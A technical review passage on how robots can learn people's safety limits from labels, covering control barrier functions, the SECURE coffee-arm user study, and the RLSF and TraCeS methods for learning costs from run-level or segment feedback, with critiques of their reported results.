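$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

V is negative in states where the robot has failed or cannot avoid failing. If every margin drops by δ, every value drops by δ too. *AnySafe* (2025) proves that a designer can therefore compute V once and apply the threshold δ afterwards, with the same result as recomputing V from the shifted margins. The robot can also stay at or above any level of V that it starts from, because the best action never lowers V. The proof assumes a perfectly computed V, which is not achievable for most robots, but it supports treating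 a user's tolerance as a level of a safety function.

### How much warning two labels can give

A middle label might also help the filter react in time. If an algorithm learns only to separate safe from unsafe states, h can be nearly flat on each side of the boundary and very steep in between. Suppose h is 1 until the arm is 2 cm from the limit, then falls steadily to zero at the limit. Where h is flat, its rate of change is zero, so the filter permits any speed. Over the last 2 cm, h falls at a rate of 50 per metre, so with a decay rate of 1 per second the arm may approach at no more than 0.02 m/s. An arm arriving at 0.5 m/s would have to lose almost all its speed at once. With brakes that slow it by 2 m/s², it needs about 6 cm to stop and overshoots the limit by 4 cm. If h instead measures distance to the limit, the filter starts to slow the same arm half a metre before the limit and requires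 braking of at most 0.5 m/s².

In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found this problem in filters that work from camera images. A neural network compresses the images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and people label images as failures or not. Earlier methods trained a classifier on these labels and used its output as the margin ℓ. In an example with a simulated car that could only steer, nearly all the actions the filter considered got similarly high scores, even when some led towards an obstacle. With a smoother margin, about half of the actions scored as less safe.

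Nakamura and colleagues also prove a bound on how steep the value function can be:

$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1,\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}$$

L_V and L_ℓ are the steepest slopes of the value function and the margin. L_f measures how far one step can drive two nearby states apart. γ is a discount factor, and both γ and γL_f are below one. The paper concludes that smooth barrier functions require smooth margins. Strictly, the bound shows that a smooth margin is sufficient, since it gives an upper limit on L_V but no lower limit. The evidence that a steep margin does harm comes from the paper's experiments.

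Their remedy adds a penalty during training rather than a third label. The penalty pulls the slope of the margin towards a chosen value along straight lines between safe and failed examples. With the same two labels, this reduced the largest jump in the margin during a run by 86%, from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, and the classifier still sorted safe states from failures about as accurately.

In the car simulation, Nakamura and colleagues compared barrier-style filters with filters that hand control to a backup policy at the last moment. The barrier-style filter changed the car's commands less than the last-moment filter with the same margin, by 45% with a smooth margin and 13% with a steep one. These percentages have different baselines. Compared directly, the two barrier-style filters changed commands by 1.1 and 1.3 on average, a difference of about 15%. The car avoided collisions in all 100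 runs with the smooth margin, in 97 with the steep one and in 41 with no filter.

The difference was larger on a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Each version had 60 trials:

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Last-moment switch, smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier-style, steep margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
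| Barrier-style, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The steep margin did not cause any spills here, but it often made the robot fail at the job, because the filter blocked the unsafe lift without steering the arm towards a safe one.

These results weaken one argument for a middle label, because two labels can produce early, gradual warnings if the training keeps the function smooth. Prabhakar and Billard's fit already favours smoothness by using rounded bumps and keeping their heights small. *ConBaT* (2023) also describes a method that learns a continuous safety score from one safe or unsafe label per demonstration. Adding a third class to an ordinary classifier might not make its warnings gradual, since its output could have two steep steps instead of one.

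The "risky" label still adds information that smoothing can't. A smoothing penalty scores states between the safe and failed examples by their geometry, so a state halfway between them gets a middling score whether or not the user would find it risky. When the user labels a run risky, its middling score is based on that person's judgement. Nakamura and colleagues had less need of this because their labels recorded a physical fact, whether the sweets had spilled. They also consider it far easier for people to say whether an image shows a failure than to give a number for how close the robot is to one. "Risky" is a compromise between a yes-or-no label and a number, but neither their experiments nor Prabhakar and Billard's compared a barrier function fitted to three labels with one fitted to two.

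### One simulated obstacle

The only evidence for the 2021 algorithm itself is one simulated task with a point on a plane. The task had a single round obstacle of radius 0.1, centred at (0.5, 0.4). Each successful run was rated at five times its smallest distance to the obstacle, and each failed run was rated −0.5. Prabhakar and Billard presented the result at an online symposium in November 2021.

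The algorithm found the obstacle, so slack variables can locate a danger from whole-run ratings in at least one simple case. But the ratings were much better than a person's labels would be. They contained no mistakes, and they depended only on distance, which h could easily represent on a plane. They also weren't limited to three values. A run that passed at 0.10 got 0.50 and one that passed at 0.12 got 0.60, whereas a person with three labels would probably have put both in the same class. The simulation therefore doesn't show how well the fitting method works with the labels safe, risky and unsafe.

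Prabhakar and Billard also planned to add rankings from real users. Their 2022 position paper cites the algorithm but reports no trial with users or with the wheelchair. Prabhakar's project page, *Learning Information-based Task Representations*, describes the method but mentions no such trial. The recent publications on Prabhakar's home page are about other subjects, such as touch sensing and human-robot teams. The coffee-arm study collected limits from real users but used a different fitting method.

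### Why this is not inverse reinforcement learning

In the 2022 paper, Prabhakar and Billard group their algorithm with inverse reinforcement learning, but it works by supervised learning, which means fitting a function to examples that come with the desired answer. Each run has a label for how safe it was, and the algorithm fits h to these labels. Inverse reinforcement learning has only the demonstrator's actions, so it needs a demonstrator model, which is an assumption about how people's actions follow from what they want.

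Because the algorithm doesn't model how demonstrators choose their actions, it can use clumsy runs. If a novice steers a wheelchair in a wobbly line past a table and labels the run safe, that run is a valid example, even though nobody would choose that path. The algorithm uses the recorded commands in the dynamics condition, but only as proof that the robot can carry them out. Unlike most inverse constraint learning methods, the algorithm also doesn't require the task reward.

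However, the algorithm depends entirely on its labels. If every run is safe or semi-safe, all the label inequalities are lower bounds, so h need not fall below zero anywhere. Inverse constraint learning could still infer a limit from any detours in those runs.

The classification also affects which evidence is relevant. Studies of how well novices demonstrate tasks are less relevant to a method that fits h to labels, which depends on whether people can judge finished runs consistently and whether those runs come close enough to the limit to show where it is.

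## What happened when people without robotics training taught a robot their limits?

In a study by Yang and colleagues, twelve people taught a real robot arm their limits. An algorithm fitted barrier functions to what they had shown, and the same people then worked beside the arm while it served coffee. The method is called SECURE, which stands for shielding with control barrier functions in inverse reinforcement learning.

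### Showing danger to a robot that stands still

A barrier function needs unsafe examples, but nobody should have to get hit by a robot or spill hot coffee to provide them. SECURE therefore has users give these examples while the robot is paused. The user first guides the robot's arm through the task by hand, then the robot replays the motion and pauses at four points. At each pause, the user moves their own arm around the robot to show which positions they consider safe and which they consider nearly dangerous. They also tilt the cup to show safe and unsafe angles. A camera above the table tracks the user's wrist and elbow.

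Yang and colleagues define near-dangerous states as a set that the robot must pass through before it can reach a dangerous state. For the coffee arm, these states form a shell around the person's arm. If the robot never enters the shell, it never touches the person, so the algorithm needs no examples of collisions.

This argument requires a shell without gaps, but the user supplies only scattered points, and the fitted function has to fill in the rest. The shell must also be thicker than the distance the robot covers in one step. The real arm received five commands per second, so at 0.5 m/s it would travel 10 cm between commands and could jump across a thinner shell. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting safety as empirical, not guaranteed.

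A paused robot also can't show users how fast it moves or how it sounds as it approaches, either of which might bother them. When Gao and colleagues asked their 41 participants what had influenced when they stopped the approaching humanoid, 35 named its speed and 29 its sound. The state that SECURE recorded on the real arm included positions but not speeds, so users could teach it that 15 cm was too close, but not that this applied only when the arm passed quickly.

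SECURE also treats the middle category differently. Prabhakar and Billard's algorithm permits semi-safe runs, but SECURE makes h negative in near-dangerous states, which forbids them. If a user considers a distance of 40 cm safe, 25 cm risky and 15 cm unsafe, Prabhakar and Billard's limit would fall between 15 and 25 cm, and SECURE's between 25 and 40 cm. SECURE leaves more room for error, but its results depend more on how the instructions are worded. A user who takes "nearly dangerous" to mean "as close as I would accept" will get a robot that stays further away than they wanted.

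### Fitting the barrier

SECURE represents h with a neural network and trains it to minimise this barrier loss:

$$L = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{safe}} \max(-h(s),\,0) \;+ \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{near-dangerous}} \max(h(s),\,0)$$

A state labeled safe adds nothing to the loss if h is 0.3 there, but adds 0.2 if h is −0.2. A state labeled near-dangerous adds 0.1 if h is 0.1. States from the task demonstrations count as safe, so a careless moment in a user's demonstration would be mislabeled.

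The loss penalizes h for having the wrong sign but does not reward a clear margin between safe and unsafe states, so even a function that is zero everywhere has a loss of zero. In practice, training can still find a useful function. Yang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot moving in a plane that already had an expert-written barrier. They trained the network on 800 safe and 800 unsafe states and checked it on a grid of nine million. It correctly classified 98.1% of the safe states and 95.9% of the unsafe ones. The expert formula supplied all the labels, so this tested how well the network could fit them rather than whether people could teach it.

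The loss also leaves out the cap on how fast h may fall. In *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) had used the same loss and trained the robot's policy to respect the cap while it learned the task. Code, rather than users, generated the near-dangerous states. This joint training reduced the collision rate from 58% to 49% in the easier of two simulated car tasks, and from 61% to 31% in a drone task. When the researchers tried joint training again for the SECURE paper, in another car simulation, the collision rate was 78%, compared with 72% for a policy with no barrier. SECURE therefore trains the barrier separately and enforces the cap while the robot is moving.

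### Finding a command that is safe and useful

The component that enforces the cap is a safety filter, which Yang and colleagues call a shield. For each command, it goes through these steps:

1. The policy proposes a bell-shaped distribution of commands, and the shield draws a batch of samples from it.
2. A model of the robot's motion predicts the state that each command would lead to. The shield rejects commands that would make h fall faster than the cap allows.
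3. If more than a set share of the batch passes (10% in the main tests), the shield averages the commands that passed.
4. If the average also passes the check, the robot carries it out. If not, the robot carries out the passing command closest to the average.

The last check is necessary because an average of safe commands can be unsafe. If half the commands move the robot to the left of the reader's hand and half move it to the right, the average moves it into the hand. Averaging is still useful because a single safe command may take the robot away from its task. When the shield instead picked one of the commands that had passed at random, the share of dangerous runs in the car simulation rose by 18 percentage points.

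Sometimes too few commands pass because the policy's distribution is concentrated around an unsafe move. SECURE then tests commands from the whole range and finds the directions that lead to negative values of h. It widens the distribution along those directions without moving its centre, then draws a new batch. If the coffee arm is heading for the reader's hand, for example, the new batch will vary more along that line, so it is more likely to include commands that slow the arm or back it away.

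Without this resampling step, the share of dangerous runs in the car simulation rose by 68 percentage points, almost to the level without a shield. Widening the distribution equally in every direction worked nearly as well for the car. But when a simulated arm pushed a top-heavy block, equal widening led to danger in 54% of runs, compared with none for SECURE.

The shield can only be as reliable as its predictions. For the real arm, Yang and colleagues assumed a model of the robot's kinematics, which predicts where the cup will go but not where the reader's hand will be by then.

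### Cars, a top-heavy block and a kitchen knife

Before the user study, Yang and colleagues compared SECURE with behaviour cloning and adversarial IRL, two methods without a barrier. In adversarial IRL, one network is trained to imitate the demonstrator and another is trained to distinguish the imitation from the real demonstrations. The second network's output serves as the reward for the first.

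There were three tasks. In the first, a simulated car had to cross an area with 16 other moving cars. In the second, a simulated arm had to push a top-heavy block to a target without toppling it. In the third, a real arm with a knife had to cut tofu while a person's arm got in the way.

| Task | Measure | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial IRL | SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Success | 17.9% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
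| Car | Danger | 65.7% | 75.4% | 4.2% |
| Block | Success | 22.7% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Block | Danger | 72.3% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Knife | Success | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Knife | Danger | 100% | 100% | 0% |

"Success" means only that the robot finished the task. With adversarial IRL, the knife robot finished in eight of ten runs, but the knife touched the person's arm in all ten. In some demonstrations for this task, the robot waited for the arm to move away, but neither method without a barrier learned to wait.

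SECURE made all three tasks much safer without reducing the success rate. The evidence from the knife task is limited, though, because each method had only ten runs. With no contacts in ten runs, the true contact rate could still be as high as about one in four. The 12.5% improvement in task completion reported in the paper's abstract comes from one more successful run.

In the car task, SECURE avoided danger but often failed to arrive. At least 46% of its runs ended in neither success nor danger. The barrier also marked 39% of the safe test states as unsafe. This may not be why the car failed to arrive, because adversarial IRL had a similar success rate without any barrier.

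SECURE also had more information than the other methods, namely the near-dangerous examples and a model of how the robot moves. The comparison therefore shows that this information is useful, but not that SECURE uses it better than another method would. None of it came from ordinary users. Code generated the near-dangerous states for the car, and the researchers provided the examples for the knife.

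### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

The user study was meant to test whether non-roboticists could provide useful examples. Ten of the participants were men and two were women, and most were under 36. The paper gives no details of their experience with robots.

Each participant taught the robot for less than an hour. They guided the arm through the coffee task five times and then showed it safe and unsafe arm positions and cup angles. The system records individual states rather than whole runs, so this produced 2,500 safe and 2,500 near-dangerous states per person.

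In a second session, each participant fetched one of four books and turned to certain pages while the robot placed the cup. Yang and colleagues varied two things. The policy, which performed the task, had learned either from that participant's demonstrations or from everybody's, and so had the barrier. All participants experienced all four combinations, with three runs of each, and filled in a questionnaire after every run. Higher scores are better:

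| Policy learned from | Barrier learned from | Task (out of 105) | Safety (out of 42) | Perceived safety (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | Own data | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own data | Pooled data | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Pooled data | Own data | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Pooled data | Pooled data | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

A pooled policy with a personal barrier scored highest on all three measures. Yang and colleagues suggest that a policy may benefit from more demonstrations, and a barrier from being personal. But no difference was statistically significant, and the averages don't clearly favour personal barriers. When the policy was learned from their own data, participants rated the personal barrier lower than the pooled one on every measure. Averaged over both policies, the pooled barrier scored about one point higher on safety and on perceived safety.

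The comments give more support to personal limits. One participant said that the robot with the personal barrier behaved "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". One person said that the robot with the pooled barrier seemed to aim the cup at their face, while another found it overly safe because it avoided their arm even from far away. One would expect both complaints if the pooled barrier is a compromise between people with different limits, but a few selected comments can't show how common such reactions were.

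An algorithm might also be able to pool data from similar users if responses to a robot fall into a few types, as Pandey and colleagues found. The barrier would then be learned from more data without having to suit everybody, but the coffee study didn't test this.

The study has three larger gaps. First, all four conditions used the shield, so the ratings can't show whether a learned limit made people feel safer than no limit. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, came closer to that comparison. Their participants steered a robot in virtual reality, either unaided or with automatic assistance and a barrier filter designed by engineers, and reported higher perceived safety and trust with the assisted version. But that version combined the assistance and the filter, so their effects can't be separated,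 and the limits were not the users' own.

The coffee study also did not test IRL, despite the method's name, because both policies came from behaviour cloning. The evidence for combining a barrier with IRL therefore comes from the tasks the researchers demonstrated or simulated.

The study's only results are ratings and comments. Yang and colleagues conclude from the high ratings that the robot was safe around the participants, but they report no counts of spills or contacts and no measured distances. The study provides evidence that ordinary users can teach SECURE in under an hour and find the result acceptable, but much less evidence about whether the robot kept to the limits they had taught it.

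### Can half the labels be wrong?

People make mistakes when they show or label limits. To imitate this, Yang and colleagues switched some of the labels in the two simulated tasks between safe and unsafe. They conclude that SECURE performs strongly even when up to 50% of the labels are wrong.

This can't be true in the ordinary sense if the wrong labels were chosen at random. The training data contained equal numbers of safe and near-dangerous states. If the labels are flipped on a random half of each, a state labelled safe is just as likely to be near-dangerous as safe, so no algorithm can learn from the labels where the danger is.

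The results are as follows:

| Labels flipped | Car: success | Car: collisions | Block: success | Block: toppled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.3% | 3.3% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 44.0% | 8.3% | 77.6% | 17.0% |
| 25% | 48.3% | 4.0% | 32.0% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 5.3% | 64.7% | 3.0% |

The block results don't support the claim of robustness. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the robot succeeded less often than adversarial IRL had without a barrier. It rarely toppled the block, but that may be because it failed to push the block properly. With half the labels flipped, the success rate had a standard deviation of 42 points across repetitions. The largest standard deviation possible with that average success rate is 48 points, so some repetitions must have gone very well and others very badly.

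The car results are harder to explain. With half the labels flipped, the car collided in only 5% of runs, compared with 72% for adversarial IRL in the same tests. The supplement gives the percentages of flipped labels but not how the researchers chose which labels to flip. They may have flipped labels in only one class. If they had changed half of the near-dangerous labels to safe and left the rest alone, every remaining near-dangerous label would have been correct, along with two-thirds of the safe ones. A learning algorithm could do quite well with such data.

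The flips may also have been random, with the car avoiding collisions for some reason unrelated to the labels. That would be a bigger problem for the paper, because the low collision rates in the main experiment would be weaker evidence that the barrier had learned where the danger was. Yang and colleagues could test this by training a barrier on randomly shuffled labels and running the car with it.

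The barrier loss gives another reason to doubt the claim. Suppose ten people label the same position, nine as safe and one as near-dangerous. The total loss is 0.2 if h is 0.2 there, 1.8 if h is −0.2, and zero if h is zero. Conflicting labels therefore pull h towards zero, even when a large majority agrees. The same can happen in a pooled barrier when users disagree about a distance. The network may still learn the right sign, but the loss doesn't ensure it.

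In two other tests in the supplement, SECURE learned the block task from less data. It still succeeded in 99% of runs with a quarter of the data, about 370 states of each kind. With a tenth, it succeeded in 91% of runs and the block toppled in 9%. Users might therefore not need the full hour of teaching, although their examples may be less varied than the researchers'.

SECURE was more sensitive to a shortage of unsafe examples. It tolerated a ratio of one unsafe state to two safe ones in the car task and one to four in the block task. At one to ten, the block robot succeeded in only 36% of runs. The car collided in 74% of runs at one to four, but that figure is less reliable because the supplement gives identical car results for one to four and one to ten. Those results are also contradictory, since they list the barrier as marking every state safe and as marking 38% of the safe states unsafe.

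### Feedback during ordinary work

SECURE users set aside time to teach. A robot could instead collect labels while people work, which would take them less effort. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested how well such labels reflect people's sense of safety.

Participants sorted crates in a virtual workshop for up to 15 minutes while a humanoid robot brought and removed the crates. They gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to indicate whether the robot had kept enough distance from the people and robots around it. One group could respond whenever they wanted, while the other had to respond after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The analysis covered 44 people, all recruited at the researchers' own institute, and excluded four others who had given no feedback.

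| | Answered when they chose | Answered when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 21 |
| Average number of answers | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of positive answers | 78% | 93% |

The answers people volunteered matched their later questionnaire scores for perceived safety much better than the prompted answers did. There was weaker evidence that the volunteered answers also tracked how close the robot had come to hitting the participant. Prompting produced more answers with no detectable increase in mental effort, but most of the prompted answers were approving. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that timing may have contributed, because the question appeared just as the robot had finished a delivery. The robots also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so participants may have considered the distance technically sufficient even when it felt too small.

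No robot learned from these labels, so the experiment can't show which group would have taught a better limit. But it does show that people give few negative examples during ordinary work. Participants who chose when to answer averaged about one thumbs down each, and those who were asked averaged fewer. By contrast, Gao and colleagues obtained boundaries from every trial, though they did not use them to teach the robot each person's limit.

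Occasional thumbs down would probably not be enough for a method like SECURE. The prompted answers contained about 13 positive labels for every negative one, and SECURE failed in the block task at a smaller imbalance. A deliberate teaching session avoids this problem because users can show as many unsafe positions as safe ones. Feedback while the robot works could then help adjust the limit, especially for things like speed that a motionless robot can't show.

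Coroiu and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found 20 publications from 2020 to 2025 in which real people's feedback trained a robot and the researchers also evaluated the effects on those people. Only one of the 20 measured perceived safety.

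## Can one label for a whole run show which moment was unsafe?

SECURE's users marked individual positions as safe or nearly dangerous. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, point out that it is easier to label a robot's whole run good or bad than to score every step. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, also note that accidents produce examples of bad runs without anyone setting out to collect them.

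Using one label for a whole run is convenient, but it makes learning harder. Suppose a coffee run lasts 20 seconds and the arm receives five commands per second, which makes 100 steps. A safe label means that all 100 steps were safe, but an unsafe label means only that at least one was unsafe, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 possible combinations of safe and unsafe steps. Working out which steps made the run unsafe is called the credit assignment problem.

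Prabhakar and Billard use slack variables to handle a version of this problem for a barrier function. Researchers in reinforcement learning instead estimate a cost for every step and train a policy to keep the total cost low. This produces a policy that avoids danger, rather than a filter that could work with any controller.

A user can reduce the ambiguity by splitting a run into parts and labelling each one. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, calculated how much this helps when each part gets a thumbs up or down. In their model, the chance of a thumbs up rises with the part's total reward. In a long part, the total can be so large that the answer is practically certain, and one better or worse action makes no visible difference. For a run of H steps divided into m parts, with rewards of at most r_max per step, the reward lost during learning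 grows with the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

With 100 steps and rewards of up to 0.5, this factor is about 72 billion for one label and 3.5 for 20 labels. These are worst-case figures, but losses in a small simulation also rose steeply as the number of labels fell. The model doesn't quite describe safety labels, because it lets good steps make up for bad ones.

### Giving every step its run's label

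*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), in which an evaluator sees a run divided into segments and labels each one. A segment can be as short as one step or as long as the whole run, and the evaluator must label it unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe. The method assumes that every step has a cost of 0 or 1 and that the limit on the total cost is known.

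Let p(s, a) be the estimated probability that taking action a in state s is safe. A segment is safe only if every step in it is safe, so

$$P(\text{segment is safe}) = \prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$$

The standard way to fit p would be maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed labels most probable. This fails for long segments. If every step has a 0.99 probability of being safe, a run of 1,000 steps has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The model then predicts that almost every run is unsafe. When an evaluator labels a run unsafe, the prediction is already correct, so the label barely changes the estimate for any step. When Chirra and colleagues tested this approach, the gradients, which tell the learning algorithm how to adjust its estimates, quickly vanished or exploded.

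They therefore changed the term for unsafe segments. The likelihood contains 1 − ∏p, the probability that at least one step is unsafe. They replaced it with ∏(1 − p), the probability that every step is unsafe. This is usually false, but it lets the algorithm treat each step separately, as if the step had inherited the label of its segment. If a step appears n_safe times in safe segments and n_unsafe times in unsafe ones, its contribution to the loss is

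$$-\,n_{\text{safe}}\log p \;-\; n_{\text{unsafe}}\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best estimate:

$$p = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

This is the share of the step's appearances that fall in safe segments. RLSF treats a step as unsafe if that share is below half.

Suppose the coffee arm passes over the middle of the table in 30 safe runs and 10 unsafe ones. The estimate is 30/40 = 0.75, so RLSF correctly allows the move. Now suppose the arm swings past a lamp. The swing is harmless, but it usually comes just before the arm hits the reader's hand, so it appears in 5 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones. The estimate is 5/25 = 0.2, so RLSF wrongly forbids the swing.

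Labeling shorter segments can correct this error. If the user labels the two halves of each run separately, and the swing always falls in the first half and the collision in the second, all 25 appearances of the swing count as safe. Only labels on single steps rule out the error.

### Why the errors lean towards caution

An unsafe step makes every segment containing it unsafe, so it never appears in a safe segment. Its estimate is therefore 0, and RLSF always forbids it. The only possible mistake is to treat a harmless step as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that, as a result, a policy's estimated cost is never lower than its true cost, so a policy that meets the limit according to the estimate also meets it in reality.

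The proof assumes that the labels are correct. If an evaluator overlooks a dangerous move in 12 of 20 runs that are otherwise safe, the move's estimate is 0.6 and RLSF allows it. The proof also requires every combination of state and action to appear in the labelled data, and it applies to the exact share of runs labelled safe for each combination. In practice, a neural network approximates these shares and may give a dangerous state a favourable estimate because nearby states are safe.

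Finally, the recorded state must include whatever makes a step unsafe. SECURE's state on the real arm left out speed. Without speed, if most passes at a given distance are slow and safe, the fast passes at that distance are counted as safe too.

Caution can also reinforce itself. When RLSF wrongly treats a region as unsafe, the policy stays away and never collects the safe runs that would correct the mistake. Treating an unsafe region as safe is easier to correct, because the policy goes there and gets runs labelled unsafe. Chirra and colleagues suggest this as one reason the policy became too conservative when they kept only the most recent labels.

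### Where RLSF needed a label for every step

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 standard simulated tasks and three driving scenarios. A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels. It gave one label per run of 500 or 1,000 steps in seven tasks and labelled every step in the others. The table shows six of the tasks. In Circle, a robot drives in a circle without crossing two boundaries. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are running robots with a speed limit. In Goal and Push, a robot avoids obstacles while reaching a target or pushing a block to it.

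| Task | One label covers | Runs labelled | Reward with RLSF | Reward with true cost known | Violations with RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 steps | 890 | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% of steps |
| Car Circle | 500 steps | 1,063 | 9.4 | 14.3 | 0.5% of steps |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 steps | 4,113 | 2,113 | 2,787 | 0.06% of steps |
| Walker2d | 1,000 steps | 4,170 | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% of steps |
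| Point Goal | 1 step | 7,892 | 24.7 | 26.2 | Cost 35.1 (limit 40) |
| Point Push | 1 step | 6,409 | 2.7 | 6.0 | Cost 30.5 (limit 35) |

One label per run was therefore enough to keep violations rare in tasks with a simple boundary or speed limit. The comparison even favours the algorithm that was given the cost, because its figures come from its best run, while RLSF's are averages.

The obstacle tasks are more like the coffee task, because the robot touches an obstacle only briefly in a long run. In these tasks, RLSF needed labels on single steps. Point Goal took 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps, or nearly eight million labels, which no person could give. With longer segments, RLSF overestimated the cost and its performance dropped significantly. The driving scenarios also needed single-step labels, but because the untrained car drove so badly that every long segment would have been labeled unsafe,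 and the labels would not have shown where the danger was.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) later compared RLSF with their own method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, also using simulated labels. In their version of the Goal task, RLSF earned a reward of 5.8 and used only 8.2 of a permitted cost of 20, while an algorithm given the cost earned 23.5. In a task with moving obstacles and buttons to press, RLSF earned −2.0 and used 4.3 of a permitted 40, while the other algorithm earned 9.0. Li and colleagues attribute these results to the overestimated cost. Chirra and colleagues found that raising the limit to compensate improved the reward in Car Circle, but nobody knows in advance how far to raise it, and raising it too far removes the guarantee.

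A learned cost can be reused on a different robot. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with a simple robot, Point, in the Circle task, then used it to train another robot, Doggo, with no new labels. Doggo broke the limit in 0.2% of steps, compared with 0.6% when it trained on the true cost, but it earned about three-quarters as much reward.

### When a violation cannot be undone

A user might tolerate one drip of coffee but not three. RLSF's labels can't capture this, because the evaluator has to call a segment unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe. The number of drips to allow would have to come from the limit on the total cost, which RLSF takes as known. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) assigns credit to partial runs so that safety can depend on their history. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) takes a similar approach and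 also assumes that once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable.

This fits spills and collisions, but fits some judgements of comfort less well. For example, a user may consider a run unacceptable when the arm comes too close, then change their mind once it backs away.

Under this assumption, the chance that a run is still acceptable can only fall or stay level. TraCeS writes it as a product of factors, one for each step:

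$$P(\text{run is acceptable}) = \prod_t f_t, \qquad f_t = \frac{P(\text{acceptable up to step } t)}{P(\text{acceptable up to step } t-1)}$$

Every factor lies between 0 and 1. A factor near 1 means the step did little further damage, and a low factor marks a step where the run probably went wrong. A small neural network estimates each factor from the run so far, so a third drip can get a much lower factor than the first.

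Suppose the factors for five steps are 1.00, 0.98, 0.99, 0.10 and 0.97. Their product is 0.094, so the run has about a 9% chance of being acceptable, almost entirely because of the fourth step. The fifth step lowers the product only slightly, even though the run has probably already failed by then. RLSF would have given all five steps the same label.

TraCeS trains directly on this formula, which looks like the product that Chirra and colleagues gave up. One difference is that the main experiments label the run at regular checkpoints, starting after 5 or 20 steps. If each factor is 0.99, the product after 20 steps is still 0.82, so an early label can change the estimates. Low and colleagues also set a minimum value for each factor to keep the calculation stable.

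### Asking for nine acceptable runs in ten

TraCeS needs neither the true cost nor the threshold at which a run becomes unacceptable. The designer chooses only the share d of runs that should be acceptable, which is 0.9 in the main tests. To use standard algorithms, TraCeS turns each factor into a cost, −ln f, and requires

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\ln f_t\Big] \le -\ln d$$

For d = 0.9, the average cost per run can be at most 0.105. The five-step run above has a cost of 2.36. Suppose one run in ten has that cost and the other nine each have a 99% chance of being acceptable. On average, 90% of the runs would be acceptable, but the average cost would be 0.245, so the policy would fail the test. To pass, only about one run in 25 could have that cost. The requirement is therefore stricter than d suggests, if the estimated probabilities are accurate.

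The limit is still soft, since up to one run in ten may be unacceptable. A designer can ask for 0.99 instead of 0.9, which gave similar results in four test tasks. TraCeS also learns by trial and error, so the robot may break the limit many times before it learns to stay within it.

### From checkpoints to one label per run

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks. A simulator with a hidden cost limit of 25 labeled each run every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks, so a run of 1,000 steps received 50 labels.

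TraCeS kept its average cost below 25 in all 12 tasks. A simpler method that also had to learn both cost and threshold did so in five. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF in six of the eight tasks where both ran, while RLSF did better in HalfCheetah and Walker2d. RLSF exceeded the limit in one task, with an average cost of 33.8. This doesn't contradict the proof that RLSF errs towards caution, because the labels followed a different rule. The simulator labelled a partial run safe as long as its total cost was below 25, so runs labelled safe could include costly steps.

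The main results give average costs, which don't show whether TraCeS met its target of 90% acceptable runs. In one task the average was 24.7, but many individual runs could still have been above 25.

The estimated costs also peaked around the moment of the violation. That is less impressive than it sounds for a run with checkpoints, since a safe label at step 20 and an unsafe one at step 40 already place the violation between them. A harder test gave TraCeS only one label at the end of each run, for 5,000 runs:

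| Task | Cost, checkpoints | Cost, one label | Reward, checkpoints | Reward, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.5 | 16.6 | 2,885 | 2,519 |
| HalfCheetah | 22.4 | 50.8 | 2,373 | 1,530 |
| AntRun | 21.4 | 26.6 | 591 | 518 |
| CarRun | 23.3 | 6.2 | 568 | 511 |

One label per run was enough to stay within the limit in two of the four tasks, and the reward was lower in all four. In HalfCheetah, the cost averaged twice the limit and varied enormously between repetitions. With thousands of runs to compare, one label per run can therefore be enough to show which moments were unsafe, but not reliably.

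### Wrong labels and a human labeller

Low and colleagues also flipped some of the checkpoint labels at random, with 1,000 labelled runs for each test. The table shows the average cost, again with a limit of 25:

| Labels flipped | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| 5% | 15.9 | 33.9 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
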